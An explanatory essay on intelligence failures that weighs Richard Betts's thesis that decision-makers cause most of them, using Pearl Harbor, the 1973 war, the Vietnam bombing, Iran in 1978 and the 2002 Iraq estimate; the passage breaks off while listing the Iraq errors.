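# Why intelligence failures often lie with decision-makers: cognitive bias, political pressure and proposed reforms

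## How intelligence reaches decision-makers and what counts as a failure

Governments pay intelligence agencies to find out what other states and armed groups can do, what they intend and what may happen next. When an attack or a revolution surprises a government, politicians and journalists usually call it an intelligence failure and look for fault in the agencies. Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 have all been called intelligence failures. The American political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major failures stem mainly from the psychology of leaders, and less from analysts missing relevant data. Whether he was right depends partly on what counts as a failure, and Gomez finds no agreed definition in the many case studies on the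 subject in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure* (2025).

### From collection to decision

In intelligence studies, a producer is an agency or analyst that collects information or writes assessments, and a consumer is a decision-maker who receives them, such as a president, a minister or a military commander. Collectors gather raw material such as agents' reports, intercepted messages, satellite photographs, diplomatic cables and newspapers. Other staff sort it for relevance and reliability. Analysts then combine it into a report, which according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2020) should make clear its "limitations and unknowns" along with its main points. The last step is dissemination, the delivery of the report to people who may act on it. Dhami and Careless (2021) start the analyst's workflow earlier, with the consumer's requirements, and allow for returns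 to previous stages.

A US estimate from 1990 illustrates how intelligence reaches decision-makers. An estimate is a written judgment about something uncertain, usually current capabilities, intentions or future events. The most formal American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate, the coordinated judgment of the US intelligence agencies on one question. Ford, in *Estimative Intelligence*, calls it their "most authoritative analytic product". Senior officials typically request one. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, which drafts judgments on behalf of all the agencies, circulates terms of reference that set the questions and the schedule. Analysts from several agencies write the text, and agency representatives review it line by line before their chiefs approve it, often months after the request.

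On October 18, 1990 the council issued an estimate titled *Yugoslavia Transformed*. Its drafters judged, in a passage that appears in the State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992*, that the country would cease to function as a federal state within a year and would probably dissolve within two. They expected bitter violence between communities, and thought that the United States and its allies could do little to preserve Yugoslav unity. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the following June, and the violence followed. Yet the estimate had little impact on American decisions, as Riehle (2025) recounts in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*

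Most assessments are shorter and reach their readers sooner. The President's Daily Brief summarizes intelligence and analysis for the president and a few senior officials. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, produces it with contributions from all of them. ODNI traces the practice to 1946. The brief in its present form dates from 1964, after a 1961 prototype for President Kennedy, according to The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief*. A briefer who presents it in person also takes the reader's questions and comments back to the analysts. In September 2026 the CIA released several dozen old briefs on Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. They show that analysts were following bin Laden's movements and support network before the 2001 attacks and were worried about possible threats to American targets,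 according to PBS News' *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida* (2026).

Some intelligence takes the form of a warning, an assessment that a harmful event may be coming, given in time for someone to act. Specialists have traditionally divided warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war to argue that this division gives policymakers a false sense of security because it encourages them to wait for certainty that may never come.

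Betts describes analysis and decision as interactive rather than sequential, and delivery can break down even when the analysis exists. Riehle notes that after the 2023 Hamas attack, the Israeli journalist Ben Kaspit blamed a new database where leaders could look up reports, which replaced officers who would bring the reports to them. Banco and Landay (2026) report in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA stopped co-authoring National Intelligence Council assessments in 2025 and that the council's output slowed. An ODNI official told them that output remained close to its historical trend, and a CIA spokesperson said that the agency participates fully in the council's work and the Daily Brief.

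### Three criteria of failure

People who judge intelligence after the event tend to use one of three measures, all of which Marrin (2012) finds problematic in *Evaluating the Quality of Intelligence Analysis*. Intelligence fails on accuracy when the assessment does not match what happened, on surprise when the event catches the leader unprepared, and on influence when the assessment does not change policy.

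In an invented case, analysts tell a prime minister in March that there is a 70 percent chance that a neighboring state will seize a disputed island by the end of June. The prime minister decides that the neighbor is bluffing and leaves the garrison unchanged. In May the neighbor lands troops. The analysts did well on accuracy, but the landing still surprised the prime minister, and their report had no influence on policy.

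Suppose instead that the prime minister believes the report but does nothing, fearing that reinforcements would provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. The landing then surprises nobody in the cabinet, though an outside observer sees no change in policy. Or suppose that the prime minister reinforces the garrison in April and no attack comes in June. The report has then changed policy and nobody has been surprised, but the forecast looks wrong.

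Surprise is an appealing test of intelligence failure. One former CIA analyst, whose remark The Cipher Brief reprinted, described averting strategic surprise as the whole point of an $80 billion intelligence service. But an event can surprise some people in a government and not others, so Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, ask who was surprised, in what way and when. In the first version of the island case, the prime minister was surprised but the analysts were not, which matters when an inquiry assigns blame.

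It is also unclear why a leader's inaction should count against the agencies. Gomez points out that policymakers are free to disagree with an assessment or disregard it, and that analysts who push harder to convince them risk advocating a policy. He describes another case that can be judged a failure or a success, depending on which part of an agency's work one examines. In 1962 American analysts wrongly judged that the Soviet Union would not place missiles in Cuba, but they advised continued surveillance in case it did, and American intelligence then detected the missiles.

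### What a single outcome can show

Accuracy is hard to apply to a probability, although it looks like the most objective of the three measures. If analysts estimate a 70 percent chance of a landing by the end of June and none occurs, they may still have judged the odds correctly, because their estimate left a 30 percent chance of no landing.

A rival team might have put the chance of a landing at 30 percent. A quiet June would then have a probability of 0.7 if the rivals were right and 0.3 if the first team was right, so it would favor the rivals by 7 to 3. Someone who had thought the two teams equally credible should now see a 70 percent chance that the rivals judged better. That is some evidence for the rivals but well short of proof, because a single outcome can refute only an estimate of 0 or 100 percent.

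A long record of estimates is far more informative than a single one. If analysts issue 100 estimates of 70 percent on unrelated questions, about 70 of the events should occur, and chance alone would put the count below 61 or above 79 only about one time in twenty. A count of 50 would be strong evidence that the analysts were overconfident. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) examined more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners and found them overwhelmingly overconfident.

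Agencies have tried to compile such records for their own work, with mixed results. Riehle describes a 1951 review in which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee re-examined 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. The reviewers classed 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". Those figures leave out events the committee had missed, including the Berlin blockade of 1948 and North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. The reviewers also conceded that equivocal wording had given them a fairly wide margin of error. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, later tried to calculate a "batting average" for American estimates and concluded that it was impossible.

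In a more recent Canadian study, Mandel and Barnes asked outside experts to code the outcomes of forecasts on the Middle East and Africa, and found false negatives in 5 percent of cases and false positives in 7 percent. But analysts had worded only about 80 percent of the forecasts clearly enough to be scored. One of the two researchers writes in Policy Options that intelligence organizations hardly ever do this kind of tracking.

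### Warnings that defeat themselves

The quiet June that follows reinforcement of the garrison poses a separate problem, which more data of the same sort will not solve. A leader who heeds a warning may change the outcome. If the attacker sees the new troops and calls off the operation, the warning looks like a false alarm. Betts and Marrin call this a self-negating prophecy. According to Riehle, General Martin Herem reportedly told his intelligence chief, soon after taking command of Estonia's defense forces in 2018, "Failure is written into your job description." Critics will blame the intelligence staff for a false alarm if they warn of an attack and mobilization deters it, and for their silence if they give no warning and war comes.

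A quiet June has at least three possible explanations. The neighbor may have planned a landing and abandoned it because of the reinforcements, abandoned it for unrelated reasons, or never planned one. Only evidence from the other side, such as canceled orders or officers' later testimony, can show which is correct. Analysts can make their reasoning clearer by estimating the probability of a landing if the government takes no new measures. But once the government acts, that condition no longer holds, and the outcome does not test the estimate.

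### Sound work and the meanings of use

These difficulties are a reason to judge the quality of an assessment separately from its outcome. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) distinguishes an estimate that doesn't match later facts from work that falls short of what good intelligence should be. Careful reasoning from the available evidence can still lead to a false conclusion, so an error alone does not prove that the analysts reasoned badly. An assessment is sound, in this sense, if the analysts drew a reasonable inference from the information they had at the time and were candid about the uncertainty.

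ODNI evaluators grade a random sample of American intelligence products each year, scoring the description of sources, the treatment of uncertainty, the consideration of alternatives and the logic of the argument from 0 to 3 each. They normally leave out accuracy because it is so hard to establish. The grades are an imperfect guide, since critics whom Riehle cites have found that evaluators can differ widely and may reward superficial compliance.

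"Use" is just as hard to define, because the word covers at least four things. A leader may read an assessment, change a belief because of it, change a decision because of it, or quote it only to justify a decision already made. Margolis similarly treats use as having several stages and forms, which may help explain why the same official uses analysis differently at different times.

Outsiders can rarely tell these apart, and often the producers cannot either. Readership is the easiest to check, and it can be low. In a 2015 survey of government consumers, only 15 percent of respondents reported having seen anything from the Office of Naval Intelligence. Influence on decisions is much harder to trace. Riehle recalls writing a report as an analyst and seeing an operation directly in line with it a few days later, but never learned whether the report had led to the operation.

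The CIA's own records have a similar weakness. From 1955 into the 1960s, the agency compiled quarterly lists of estimates that had contributed to national security policy. One list cites a July 1958 estimate as a source for a policy paper dated May 1958. Riehle infers that the National Security Council must have heard the estimate's contents while it was still in draft. That is plausible, but the dates alone would also fit an estimate that came after the decision.

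The table below combines whether an assessment was sound with whether the leader used it. An assessment counts as used if the leader weighed it in reaching a decision, even if the leader then had reasons to do nothing.

| | Used | Not used, or cited only as justification |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound assessment** | Neither kind of failure, even if events turn out badly | Policy failure |
| **Unsound assessment** | Intelligence failure | Both an intelligence failure and a policy failure |

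The lower right cell counts as both because the analysts did poor work and the leader decided without examining it, so a good outcome would be luck. When leaders use an unsound assessment, the failure is partly theirs if they pressed analysts to reach a welcome conclusion, which is one form of politicization. When a sound assessment goes unused because it arrived late or never arrived, the fault lies with the producers.

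The Yugoslavia estimate seems to fit only partly in the upper right cell, which is for sound assessments that leaders neglected. Gomez counts it as a success for its accuracy and a failure for its lack of effect. But its accuracy was uneven, because the drafters also thought a full-scale war between the republics unlikely, a judgment that the fighting in Croatia in 1991 soon put in doubt.

According to Riehle, *CIA Support to Policymakers*, by Treverton and Miles, found that both policymakers and the estimate's drafters contributed to its being ignored. Senior officials were preoccupied with unrest in the Soviet Union, and two of them, Brent Scowcroft and Lawrence Eagleburger, considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and resisted the estimate's conclusion. The drafters said that the United States could do little, but offered no other analysis of what it might do. An official who accepted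 the estimate and turned to other business would therefore have left much the same record as one who never read it.

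## The argument that decision-makers cause most failures

Betts first made his case after the Vietnam War and a round of congressional inquiries into the American agencies. He wrote in 1978 that in the best-known failures, collectors of raw information had seldom made the most crucial mistakes, analysts had made them occasionally, and decision-makers had made them most often. He put the point more broadly in his 2007 book *Enemies of Intelligence*: "Failures occur more often at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence." Dujmovic (2007), who reviewed the book in the CIA's journal, gives this as Betts's reason for expecting only marginal gains from better analytic procedures.

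### Four premises

The argument starts from the premise that someone in government usually has relevant information, or even a correct estimate, before a disaster. Betts observed in a 1980 article that most major wars since 1939 had begun with surprise attacks, and that the victims of most of these attacks had substantial evidence beforehand (quoted in Wirtz, 2024, *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*). In his study of Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union, Barton Whaley listed 84 warnings that were available to Stalin.

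Another premise is that leaders often dismiss correct assessments. Stalin suspected that provocateurs were behind the warnings of a German invasion. In late July 1990, Charles Allen, the US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, issued a "warning of war" memorandum about Iraq's ability to occupy much of Kuwait. He then took satellite images of the Iraqi buildup to the National Security Council. The Bush administration did nothing to preempt the invasion, which came about a week later.

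Betts argues that the causes of such neglect are psychological and political. *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (Trujillo, 2012) quotes him blaming wishful thinking, disregard for professional analysts and, above all, the "premises and preconceptions of policy makers". Leaders also lack time. Betts recalls that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never read all the analysis relevant to his work.

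The last premise is that reorganizing the agencies does not address these causes. After Israel failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973, proposed reforms included a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. In a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts matched each proposal with a body that the United States had already created. American agencies had still failed to foresee the same war.

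These premises implicate decision-makers only if a correct assessment reached them. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo warning about the number of men from the Middle East attending flight schools in Arizona. The memo circulated at FBI headquarters, but according to Wirtz nobody showed it to the FBI director, the White House or the CIA. The information existed, as Betts's first premise requires, but the president had no chance to dismiss it.

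### Warning, evaluation and planning

Betts examines how analysis fails to inform decisions in three kinds of intelligence work. One is attack warning, in which analysts have to judge an enemy's intentions in time for someone to act. Evidence of the attack on Pearl Harbor existed, but it did not move up through the layers of management quickly enough. Some of the fault therefore lies with agencies that are slow or reluctant to pass reports on. When such evidence does reach leaders, they tend to doubt it if it contradicts the prevailing view.

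Evaluating operations means judging whether a war effort is working while the war is still going on. Drawing mainly on Vietnam, Betts found that agencies involved in the fighting, such as military intelligence, reported more optimistically than agencies that were not, such as the CIA. Leaders who received both kinds of report tended to prefer the one that supported their policy. Ford, in *Why CIA Analysts Were So Doubtful About Vietnam*, gives a similar explanation from inside the agency. CIA officers were not responsible for training the South Vietnamese army, and the agency's analysts felt less policy pressure than their Defense Department colleagues.

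Strategic planning requires estimates of what an adversary will be able to do years ahead and what it will want. With little evidence and large budgets at stake, agencies may judge future threats with their own spending in mind, and leaders can use a vague estimate to justify a weapon or mission they already favor. Trujillo notes that intelligence and policy become hard to tell apart in this kind of planning.

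Betts's thesis seems to fit the evaluation of operations best, because leaders often have competing assessments and must choose between them. The bombing of North Vietnam is the example he documents most fully.

### The bombing of North Vietnam

The United States began regular bombing of North Vietnam in early 1965, in a campaign code-named Rolling Thunder. Officials wanted to slow the flow of men and supplies to communist forces in the South and hoped to break the will of the government in Hanoi. In a June 1964 memorandum on Laos, CIA analysts had already criticized the results of air strikes in the region.

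In November 1965 the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed destroying North Vietnam's oil storage. The country imported all its petroleum products, and 13 sites held 97 percent of its storage capacity, so the target looked ideal. *The Air War in North Vietnam*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, includes a chronology of what followed. A special intelligence estimate in February 1966 judged that heavier bombing that included the oil sites would not prevent Hanoi from supporting a higher level of operations that year. On June 8 the CIA estimated that losing the bulk storage would not by itself stop Hanoi's essential war activities. But around the end of May, President Johnson had already decided to approve the strikes.

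American aircraft hit the oil sites on June 29. By August 1 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's analytic service, calculated that the strikes had destroyed 70 percent of the large bulk storage but only 7 percent of the dispersed storage. North Vietnam unloaded tankers onto barges and brought in more oil in drums. On September 12 the CIA and DIA reported jointly that they saw no oil shortages, no insurmountable transport problems and no weakening of popular morale.

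The CIA repeated the judgment the following spring, concluding in memoranda of May 12, 1967 that the bombing had neither eroded morale nor materially reduced North Vietnam's ability to support the war. Four days later Johnson approved a strike on a power plant a mile from the center of Hanoi. On August 20 American aircraft flew 209 sorties, the most of the war up to then.

The record so far largely matches Betts's account, but the CIA was not consistently pessimistic. Betts himself cites two CIA memoranda from June 1965 that were more optimistic, and McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, brought one of them directly to the president's attention. The agencies' joint estimate of July 1965 was also optimistic, stating that destroying the oil facilities and other targets around Hanoi and Haiphong, and cutting the supply lines from China, might even prevent an increase in large-scale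 Viet Cong activity. The CIA's *The Role of Airstrikes in Attaining US Objectives in North Vietnam* forecasts that an expanded campaign "should begin to bite" into the traffic that kept the economy running. The Pentagon history's chapter on the oil debate includes the heading "The CIA Recommends Escalation".

Robert Biles, a Senate researcher, reviewed the Pentagon history for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972). He found no sign that any major agency had expected bombing to push Hanoi's support for the war below its existing level. But he thought the agencies had tended to adjust their estimates to the growing pressure for escalation. In December 1965 the CIA's Board of National Estimates considered Hanoi's will virtually unshakable in the short run, while DIA, the National Security Agency and the military services' intelligence branches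 had some hope of eventually breaking it.

Much of the analysts' optimism concerned heavier bombing that nobody had yet tried, while much of their pessimism concerned bombing that had already taken place, so a leader who wanted to escalate could quote them in support. In his 1965 advice to Johnson, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara quoted a CIA estimate that the communists would probably not change their strategy unless they lost hope of outlasting the Americans in the South and the North was under "continuing and increasingly damaging punitive attack". The estimate was cautious about the prospects, but it could also be used to argue for more bombing.

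Not all consumers of intelligence ignored the bad news. The oil strikes disappointed McNamara so much that he never recommended another major escalation of the air war. In October 1966 he advised Johnson to hold the bombing steady, and Johnson agreed in November. The Pentagon historians attributed much of McNamara's change of mind to a study by outside scientists. The Joint Chiefs pressed for more bombing throughout, and in August 1967 a Senate subcommittee condemned the administration for not following military advice.

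When Johnson acted against the CIA's assessments, he was often moving closer to what his generals advised. His own preconceptions may have determined his choices, but conflicting expert advice and the political risk of overruling the military could have led to the same ones. Biles cautions that the Pentagon history contains only part of what the agencies told policymakers, so the effect of intelligence on the decision to escalate remains unknown. Ford, less cautiously, writes that nobody in the administration wanted to listen to the analysts' warnings in 1964 and 1965, and that frustration in the field began to change senior officials' minds only around 1966.

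### Inevitable failures and failures by consumers

Betts claims both that intelligence failures are inevitable and that consumers of intelligence cause most of them. Either claim could be true without the other, though readers often merge them. Ambiguous evidence and enemy deception might sometimes mislead analysts even under a perfectly attentive president. Alternatively, leaders might cause nearly every failure but learn to cause fewer.

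The claim that intelligence failures are inevitable is much easier to defend than the claim that decision-makers cause most of them. Suppose that a country's agencies make 200 important judgments a year, and that each has an independent 99 percent chance of being right. The probability of a year without an error is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. Over ten years, the chance of a perfect record is practically zero. Betts's claim is similarly modest. He accepts that marginal reforms may make errors less likely and denies only that they can eliminate them. To show that decision-makers cause most failures, he would need to know how many failures came from each cause.

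His 2007 classification of the "enemies of intelligence" mainly concerns whether failures are inevitable. Outside enemies are the foreign adversaries who hide their plans and capabilities. Innocent enemies are organizational faults such as negligence, gaps in coverage and missing skills, and Dujmovic reports that most public debate concentrates on these. Inherent enemies are the limits of human perception, memory and imagination, together with unavoidable trade-offs. For example, spending longer checking analysis delays its delivery, and sharing information more widely makes it less secure.

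None of these categories consists of decision-makers. The inherent enemies come closest, since they limit leaders' reasoning, but Betts writes that they "pervade the process no matter who is involved", which includes analysts. The classification helps explain why failures will continue, but it doesn't establish that most of them begin with decision-makers.

### What a count would need

The 1978 sentence applied only to the best-known cases. The 2007 sentence, as Dujmovic quotes it, has no such limit, so it needs support from a wider set of cases. A researcher measuring the share of failures that leaders cause would have to sample from all failures, including small ones that no commission investigated. Measuring how often leaders mishandle warnings would require data on all warnings, including false ones that leaders were right to dismiss.

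Famous disasters are a poor guide to how well leaders judge warnings. Suppose a government receives 100 warnings of attack over several decades, of which five are correct. Its leaders dismiss 90 of the false warnings and two of the correct ones. A historian who studies only the surprise attacks will find just the two correct warnings they dismissed, and may conclude that these leaders did not heed warnings. Betts, who was aware of this problem, repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied each year that war was coming and was "only wrong twice".

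Investigations after a disaster add to the bias. Officials search the files for anything that pointed to the attack, and in a large intelligence service they will nearly always find something. They rarely search as thoroughly after a minor misjudgment or a quiet year. Successes also leave fewer traces. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, introduced an interview with Betts by noting that thwarted attacks are far more numerous than successful ones but attract less attention.

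A researcher would also need an agreed definition of failure. Koshinsky (2021), in *Defining Intelligence Failure*, derived 33 definitions from more than 210 sources. Ikani, in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures, and instead places their outcomes on a spectrum between the two. A count of failures on that spectrum depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff for failure.

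Suppose researchers agreed on a list of ten failures. Only leaders erred in three, only analysts erred in three, and both erred in four. If every error counts, leaders and analysts each contributed to seven failures. If the blame goes to the last person who could have prevented each failure, leaders are responsible for seven and analysts for three, because leaders normally decide after analysts report and so take the blame for the four shared failures. Neither rule is obviously wrong, but leaders are at fault more often than analysts only under the second.

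Real cases are no easier to classify. Trujillo applied Betts's theory to the September 11 attacks and classed them as a policy failure. Presidents Clinton and Bush both knew of the threat from bin Laden, but the Bush cabinet did not meet to consider a draft of a new al-Qaeda policy until September 4, 2001. Marrin also called the attacks a policy failure, and criticized the 9/11 Commission for inferring from the weak response that leaders could not have understood the danger. But Betts himself, in his 2007 book, identified the main intelligence failure before the attacks as "insufficient collection of unambiguous information", which is a failure by the producers of intelligence.

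Betts made a similar judgment about the 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to a review in The American Interest, he saw it as a failure more of collection than of analysis, and thought the estimate was the proper one to make from the evidence. These two failures had made reform politically unavoidable in Washington. Betts could still be right about the longer run of cases, since even in these two, leaders may have made worse mistakes than the collectors did. But his reading of them shows that the blame depends heavily on whether the person classifying a failure asks who lacked information or who failed to act.

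### Who writes the history

The people who could do the coding often have a stake in the result. Former intelligence officers wrote much of the literature. Dujmovic records in *Building an "Intelligence Literature"* that the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, whose purpose was to collect the profession's best thinking, had published more than 1,200 articles by its fiftieth anniversary. Every member of its editorial board is a serving or former intelligence officer, according to the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2024). Ford, whose account of Vietnam is very favorable to the analysts, held senior positions at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council.

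According to a review in The American Interest, Betts complains that official inquiries rest on a handful of incidents and that their members tend to be either distinguished amateurs or experts with some connection to the failure. The reviewer discloses that he and Betts have been friends since graduate school and worked together on the Senate's intelligence investigation of the 1970s.

Leaders' memoirs tend to blame the agencies instead, also out of self-interest. Testimony against the witness's own side therefore deserves extra weight, and both sides have produced some. In his memoir *In Retrospect*, McNamara conceded that the CIA's warnings on Vietnam had been correct and that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong". In *The Costly Failures of Intelligence*, the former CIA analyst Goodman (2024) takes the opposite view to Ford's on where the weakness lies, rating the collection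 of intelligence as excellent overall but finding the analysis lacking. Goodman has publicly criticised the agency for years, so his testimony is less surprising than McNamara's. Both men describe what they saw, and neither can supply the missing denominator.

### Recent revisions

Scholars still argue over Betts's 1978 thesis. Wirtz draws two propositions from Betts's work: that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, and that failures are inevitable. Together they form a paradox, because they imply that governments will keep being surprised by things someone in their service could have told them.

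Ariel Levite and Erik Dahl have challenged the pessimism in this view. Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers had learned where the Japanese fleet was heading. He argued that leaders are likely to act on an accurate, credible warning. Dahl emphasizes actionable intelligence, meaning information specific enough for officials to act on. If they are right, better collection could prevent many surprises, and the fault in past cases lay more with intelligence producers than Betts allowed.

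Wirtz replies that good signals before a success do not prove that signals were missing before the failures. Allen's warning about Kuwait met Dahl's standard for actionable warning, but it led to no preemptive action. Wirtz concedes that even in hindsight nobody can point to evidence before September 11 that would have met that standard. Officials knew who the enemy was and suspected that an attack was near, but they didn't know what form it would take or where it would happen.

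He concludes that success depends less on better information than on whether a warning reaches decision-makers in time and whether they are receptive to it. This only partly supports Betts, because receptivity depends on decision-makers, but agencies share responsibility for delivering warnings on time, as the Phoenix memo shows.

*Intelligence Failure Reframed* (Gentry, 2008) defines intelligence failure as a state's failure to produce and use information about threats, or about opportunities it could exploit. Using CIA cases, Gentry examines how policymakers affect intelligence through their policies and their leadership of the agencies. He also looks at the departments that carry out policy, which may be unwilling or unable to respond to orders and may create vulnerabilities that foreign actors exploit.

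This definition includes failures caused by neither analysts nor leaders. If analysts warn of an attack on an embassy and the president orders better protection, but the responsible department never installs it, the state has failed even though the analysts and the president did their jobs. The definition also counts a leader's failure to use a sound assessment as an intelligence failure, so the share of failures involving leaders would rise without any new evidence about how leaders behave.

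## Cases where the analysts were wrong

Betts's argument assumes that before most disasters someone in the intelligence services had the right answer, or at least the evidence for it. In several of the best-known failures, analysts drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. In others, the decisive evidence may never have reached them. A leader who trusted the analysts in those cases would also have been wrong.

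### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The idea that the evidence is usually available beforehand owes much to the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She divided the information available in 1941 into signals, which pointed to what Japan was about to do, and noise, the much larger number of reports that were irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and officials in Washington expected a Japanese attack somewhere, but it was easy to tell the signals from the noise only after December 7.

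Before Pearl Harbor, analysts thought Japan was unlikely to attack the United States because it could not expect to win the war that would follow, according to a summary of Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study guide for a US Air Force school. If Japan did attack, the Philippines seemed the logical target. American forces were also tired from several high alerts in 1940 and 1941, none of which had been followed by an attack. In a foreword to the book, reproduced by SKMurphy (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling called the failure "cumulative, widespread, and rather drearily familiar".

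Wohlstetter's account supports only half of Betts's argument. The information existed, but if analysts could not pick out the signals, nobody had given leaders an assessment to dismiss.

In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), Levite argued that the decisive signals were missing before Pearl Harbor. The diplomatic messages that Americans could read never named Hawaii as a target, because Tokyo had not told its diplomats about the plan. The Japanese navy's main operational code was still largely unreadable. By the Battle of Midway in June 1942, codebreakers could read enough of it for Admiral Nimitz to have carriers waiting. Dahl also thinks Wohlstetter was wrong about the attack, according to a review of his work in the CIA's *Constructing Cassandra*.

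In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay within Pearl Harbor, area by area. The Americans intercepted the request and had translated it by October. Japanese consulates were reporting on ships in other ports too, so the request was harder to recognize as a signal then than it is now. Those other reports are much what Wohlstetter meant by noise.

In a 1989 review, Betts replied to Levite that Midway was a poor comparison with Pearl Harbor. By June 1942 the United States and Japan were already at war, so nobody had to persuade Nimitz that Japan would attack somewhere. Before Pearl Harbor, American leaders would first have had to accept that Japan would start a war with the United States. Both the information and the readiness to believe it improved between December and June, so comparing the two battles cannot separate their effects.

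Betts's own view of the September 11, 2001 attacks, however, is close to Levite's, since he mainly blamed a lack of unambiguous information. Leaders share some responsibility for that lack, because they decide how to fund and organize collection. Policymakers also did not correct the disconnect between foreign intelligence and domestic law enforcement. Defense Media Network's *Prevailing Beliefs*, based on an interview with Wirtz, counts a dozen panels and congressional reports that had criticized it in the decade before the attacks.

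### Israel in 1973

In the autumn of 1973, Israel had many signs of a coming war, but its analysts explained them away. Aman, the military intelligence directorate, was responsible for the national estimate of whether war was likely. Its senior analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called these two beliefs "the concept".

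Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike Israel's airfields. This belief rested on good sources and was probably correct at first. But in the autumn of 1972 President Sadat dropped that condition and began to plan a limited attack across the Suez Canal. Aman's analysts missed this change, and they grew more confident in May 1973, when they discounted an alarm and no attack came.

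By early October 1973 Egypt and Syria had massed troops on both fronts, and the families of Soviet advisers were leaving. On October 5 analysts at Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, described the Egyptian deployment in detail in a written survey but concluded that the probability of war was low. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Aman, gave Prime Minister Golda Meir the same judgment that day. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Southern Command, had written two memoranda arguing that an Egyptian exercise was cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass them on.

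Early on October 6 the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that a trusted Egyptian source expected an attack by evening. Meir approved a full mobilization of the reserves that morning. The attack began at about two in the afternoon, before most reservists could reach the front. This poses a problem for Betts's argument, because Meir acted within hours once an intelligence chief gave her a clear warning.

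The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, recommended removing Zeira and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar. It cleared Meir and her defense minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct responsibility, which many Israelis thought too lenient. Both had shared the generals' confidence that Egypt was too weak to attack, but Aman, which had repeatedly told them so, made the main error.

### Iran in 1978

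American analysts knew too little about the people who were about to take power in Iran. Kitchens recounts in *Crisis and Intelligence* that the agencies, while preparing an estimate in 1975, concluded that the Shah's regime was rigid and fragile and would probably collapse under a severe shock. But they missed how widely and deeply Iranians opposed him.

Violent demonstrations were spreading in Iran by the summer of 1978, yet the CIA judged in an August paper that the country was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation". The agencies also began a new National Intelligence Estimate but never finished it. CIA and DIA analysts thought that the Shah's power rested on the army and the security services, so it was enough to watch their loyalty and his self-confidence. Analysts at the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research gave more weight to popular support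 and the economy, and wanted to know what was uniting intellectual dissidents with religious traditionalists. As the crisis deepened, analysts came to see the estimate as a distraction from more urgent work. Leaders therefore received accurate reports of individual riots but no coordinated judgment on whether the regime would survive. The Shah left Iran on January 16, 1979.

Intelligence collection was weakest on the clergy, where it mattered most. According to Kitchens, embassy officers did not meet directly with religious leaders until March 1978, so they failed to grasp how well the clergy could organize.

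A House subcommittee that investigated in 1979 blamed both producers and users of intelligence and called their failings "intertwined". It found that collection and analysis were weak, and that policymakers' faith in the Shah had discouraged collection on his opponents and left analysts with no incentive to question whether he could stay in power. Senior officials paid too little attention to Iran until October 1978, when they were also busy with arms control, China and the Egyptian-Israeli peace talks.

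Kitchens thinks the criticism of the intelligence is not entirely fair, because the United States had much accurate information about major events. He gives more weight to the speed of the revolution and to leaders' belief in the Shah. But his own account of the missing contacts and the abandoned estimate seems to support the subcommittee.

The CIA hired Jervis to find out why its analysis had failed. He found that analysts had expected the Shah to use force if the protests became truly dangerous, so when he held back, they inferred that the protesters were not very powerful. Wirtz told Defense Media Network that the analysts failed to appreciate how hard the Carter administration was pressing the Shah to hold back. Their reasoning was also very hard to disprove in time, because a crackdown would have suggested that the Shah was in control, and restraint suggested that he did not need to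 crack down.

### Iraq's weapons in 2002

The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq exaggerated the threat. Written to a deadline of a few weeks, it judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. It said Iraq probably had at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents, and possibly as much as 500. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no significant stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons program. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about these weapons.

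The errors differed from one type of weapon to another:

- **Biological weapons:** Analysts relied heavily on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories. A German service controlled access to him, and the CIA could not question him before the war. He had invented the story.
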